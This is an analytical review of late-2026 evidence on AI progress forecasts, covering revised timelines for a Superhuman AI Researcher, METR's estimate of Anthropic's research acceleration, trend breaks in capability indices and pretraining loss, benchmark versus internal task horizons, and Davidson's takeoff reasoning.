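In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger revision in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now focused on the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than employ the best human researchers in the world without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before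 2028.

The most important reason was new evidence from METR. After looking at Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast would not have been surprising. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Their August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

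The group then tried several ways of dating the milestone.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend employees' reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speedup per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
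| Keep only runs of the full model in which AI speeds up progress 1.7-fold in November 2026 | February 2027 |

The last method runs the full model many times with different assumptions and discards runs that don't match METR's estimate. The remaining runs tend to be those in which AI is already good at research. Also requiring a speedup of only 1.2 in May 2026 made the forecast date later.

Unlike the April revision, this one had little to do with measuring the same models in a new way. But the evidence for it depends on two rough numbers from METR. If Anthropic's progress has sped up only 1.3-fold and AI caused 80% of that, AI's contribution is a factor of about 1.2, the level assumed for May. That would remove most of the reason for moving the dates.

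### When the capability trends bent

METR's estimate draws on a change in the slope of Anthropic's own capability index, the AECI. The public ECI had already shown a similar change. An earlier Epoch AI analysis found that growth in the best ECI score sped up by 90% in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. Epoch AI's newer rates, 14 points a year with reasoning models and 6 without, differ by a factor of 2.3. The two analyses use different data and group the models differently, so the estimated speedup depends partly on the method.

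Two measures could both show progress speeding up in the same year for the same artificial reason, so their agreement doesn't by itself confirm that it did. METR's original suite combined short, single-step tasks with much longer ones. If a model's success rate on single steps rises from 90% to 95%, a gain of 0.75 logits, its success rate on a task that needs 20 such steps in a row rises from 12% to 36%, a gain of 1.4 logits. A steadily improving model could therefore seem to speed up as it moves from the short tasks to the long ones. The ECI would have a similar problem if its newer reasoning tests separate models more sharply and the fit doesn't fully correct for that.

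The break in Anthropic's trend came later. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thought AI probably drove much of the acceleration but had no decisive evidence.

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running page of comments that extends into late 2026, offers another explanation. In 2024 the leading edge of the ECI sped up because OpenAI sped up, and Anthropic's models showed no break at that time. Anthropic's came in late 2025 and was also about twofold. Each company has therefore accelerated once, and the frontier as a whole has not become four times as fast. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's acceleration, because the agents of 2024 weren't good enough. Anthropic may simply have scaled up the same kind of reasoning training a year later.

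Epoch AI's scores fit this account. Anthropic's best models gained about 12 points a year from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, then about 22 points a year up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. OpenAI's gained about 16 points a year between its first reasoning models and GPT-5.5 Pro. However, Anthropic released its first reasoning model in February 2025, about eight months before its gains sped up, so the speedup would have to come from the scale of reasoning training rather than its invention.

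Mythos Preview makes the AECI trend even harder to interpret, because it belonged to a new and larger family of models, and a one-time jump can look like a steeper slope. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) replotted METR's chart, on which the recent slope is 29 points a year. The data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, but they don't fit a jump with no change in slope. If 29 points a year is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15, and 1.63 times that is about 25. The two readings differ by only four points after a year, so it will take several more models to tell which is right.

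The cause of the upward bend matters more for takeoff than the exact slope. If AI is speeding up research, each better model should speed it up more, and the line should keep bending upward. If Anthropic instead adopted a better training method, the line should be steeper but straight. Data from other companies would help distinguish these explanations, since late adoption of reasoning would not easily explain a second bend in OpenAI's trend.

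### Pretraining loss

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed a measure that doesn't involve benchmarks. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that training a model to predict text is the main source of its intelligence, and that companies should compare how well their models do it. The usual measure is pretraining loss, or log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/N) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)

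A language model's loss on a text is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave each token before seeing it. A perfect predictor has a loss of zero. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If the logarithms are natural, a loss of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37%, and 0.76 means 47%.

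Current models are not close to a ceiling on loss, and measuring it requires no answer key. Loss also shows the most dramatic acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate and almost three years at the old one.

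The factor of seven partly reflects how slow the earlier period was. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss, although OpenAI released them nearly three years apart. The loss had fallen by 0.08 in the year between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which Epoch AI dates to March 2022 and March 2023. The 2026 rate is about twice the rate in that year.

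*gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the forum LessWrong, gives an ordinary explanation for both the pause and the drop. It says that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from about March 2026, as the result of two years of research coming together. OpenAI could then have applied its accumulated ideas to a backlog of computing power in a few quick steps. If so, the steep part of the curve reflects catching up and shouldn't continue for long. gw treats this as the default explanation but doesn't claim it is proven.

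The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but says it is possible, because OpenAI used only a small amount of held-out text. That text also came from OpenAI's own code, so a model trained on more code could improve faster on it than on other writing.

OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which may also have distorted the measured loss. Suppose the old tokenizer divided a passage into 100 tokens and the new one into 90. A model that predicted the passage as well as before would have the same total error spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would rise from 0.91 to 1.01. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change could have hidden real progress after GPT-4 and made the flat stretch look flatter. It would not explain the fall in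 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again.

Loss also leaves out the second stage of training, reinforcement learning. In December, Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve in reply to Pachocki. Kaplan agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for predicting a model's strength after pretraining. But Pachocki wanted companies to agree not to pass certain levels of loss until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan thinks such limits have drawbacks that companies would need to address.

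OpenAI's models show how far loss and capability can separate. The table pairs models with similar losses.

| Models with similar loss | ECI of the earlier model | ECI of the later model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 | 126.2 | 153.3 | 27.1 |
| GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 | 137.6 | 158.7 | 21.1 |

Under a limit based on loss alone, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 would have counted as nearly the same model. The limit also would not have reflected the arrival of reasoning, the largest change in the ECI trend. Between December 2025 and October 2026, by contrast, the loss of OpenAI's models fell much faster than before, while its best ECI score rose by about 14 points, close to its usual pace.

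The trend in OpenAI's loss bends in 2026, but the ECI and METR's own index, the MCI, show no similar break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes METR's tentative explanation, which is that models differ in how much they gain from producing more output tokens, for instance by reasoning for longer. A model with a better base but less skill at using extra tokens could score about the same as its predecessor. METR described the note proposing this explanation as less thoroughly reviewed than its usual research.

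### Benchmark horizons and work inside companies

Naam argues that horizons are far shorter for real work, based on OpenAI's report on research acceleration and the model card for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which describe how the companies use AI internally. Naam also estimated METR-style horizons for the same models from their ECI scores. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. By the same comparison, horizons from the *AI 2027* scenario were more than 110 times too long.

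Naam also reconstructs a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September and calls it 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

The benchmark horizons in these ratios are estimated from ECI scores, but they can be checked against METR's direct measurements. Kinniment and colleagues found 50% horizons of up to 27 hours in November. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of that, it is a little over five hours, or 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes. This supports a gap roughly as large as Naam found for matched models, but not the larger ratio of 133.

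Part of the gap could come from whose time the companies counted. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's own software to fix the same problems. If OpenAI's 12 minutes is the time an experienced employee would need, the same work might take a newcomer 1 to 3.6 hours. That would reduce the factor of 33 to roughly 2 to 7. If OpenAI's figure already assumes a newcomer's time, this would not explain the gap.

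Naam answers three objections. The first is that the ECI may not be the best basis for estimating a time horizon, and the comparison with METR's direct results suggests that this matters more for the larger ratios. The second is that Anthropic may be far ahead of the other two companies. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has published less detailed data, which Naam criticizes. The third is that some of the internal tasks may be impossible.

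Impossible tasks would create a ceiling effect. If β is 1, a model's 80% horizon is normally a quarter of its 50% horizon. If 15% of the tasks are impossible, perhaps because models lack access to a necessary file, the model can pass at most 85%. Its 80% horizon then falls to a sixteenth of what its 50% horizon would be without those tasks. If 20% are impossible, it has no 80% horizon. A modest number of such tasks could therefore explain a fourfold gap or more, although the cause may not matter to an employee who has to deal with the failures.

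A constant 33-fold gap between the benchmark horizon and OpenAI's internal horizon would delay a forecast by about five doublings, or 18 months at METR's latest rate, without changing its shape. But Naam claims the gap is growing, because the internal horizon rose much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October. If that continues, no fixed delay will correct the forecast. However, four months is a short period for judging a trend, and companies may give AI harder work as it improves, which would hold down the measured success rate.

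### What faster progress means for takeoff

The same evidence can change forecasts of when AI research will be fully automated more than forecasts of how fast progress will be afterward. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) reports that METR's report on Anthropic made him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that automation will lead to rapidly accelerating progress.

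The second conclusion depends on a loop in which better models do more research work, which increases total research effort and so produces better models. Suppose that ten more ECI points double research labour but raise total effort by only 50%, because computing power stays the same. If each ten-point gain needs the same effort as the last, successive gains take 12 months, 8 months, 5.3 months and so on, and the whole series finishes within three years. If each gain needs 60% more effort than the one before, they take 12 months, 12.8 months, 13.7 months and so on, and progress slows even though AI does most of the work.

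The units of the ECI don't affect this calculation. Counting ten points as one or a hundred would give the same number of months, so the forecast doesn't require a true scale of capability, though it does require good estimates of how much labour AI adds and how quickly further progress becomes harder.

Davidson thinks the recent evidence is strongest for the first step, since a moderate increase in the ECI brought a large increase in useful research labour. The evidence on the second step is more limited. Progress has sped up about twofold without a shortage of computing power for experiments, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that bottleneck. A shortage could still appear later, and some new algorithms may work only in larger training runs than the company can afford. Davidson sees a small positive sign on the last step, because some recent gains came from reinforcement learning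 making progress easier and not from a greater research effort.
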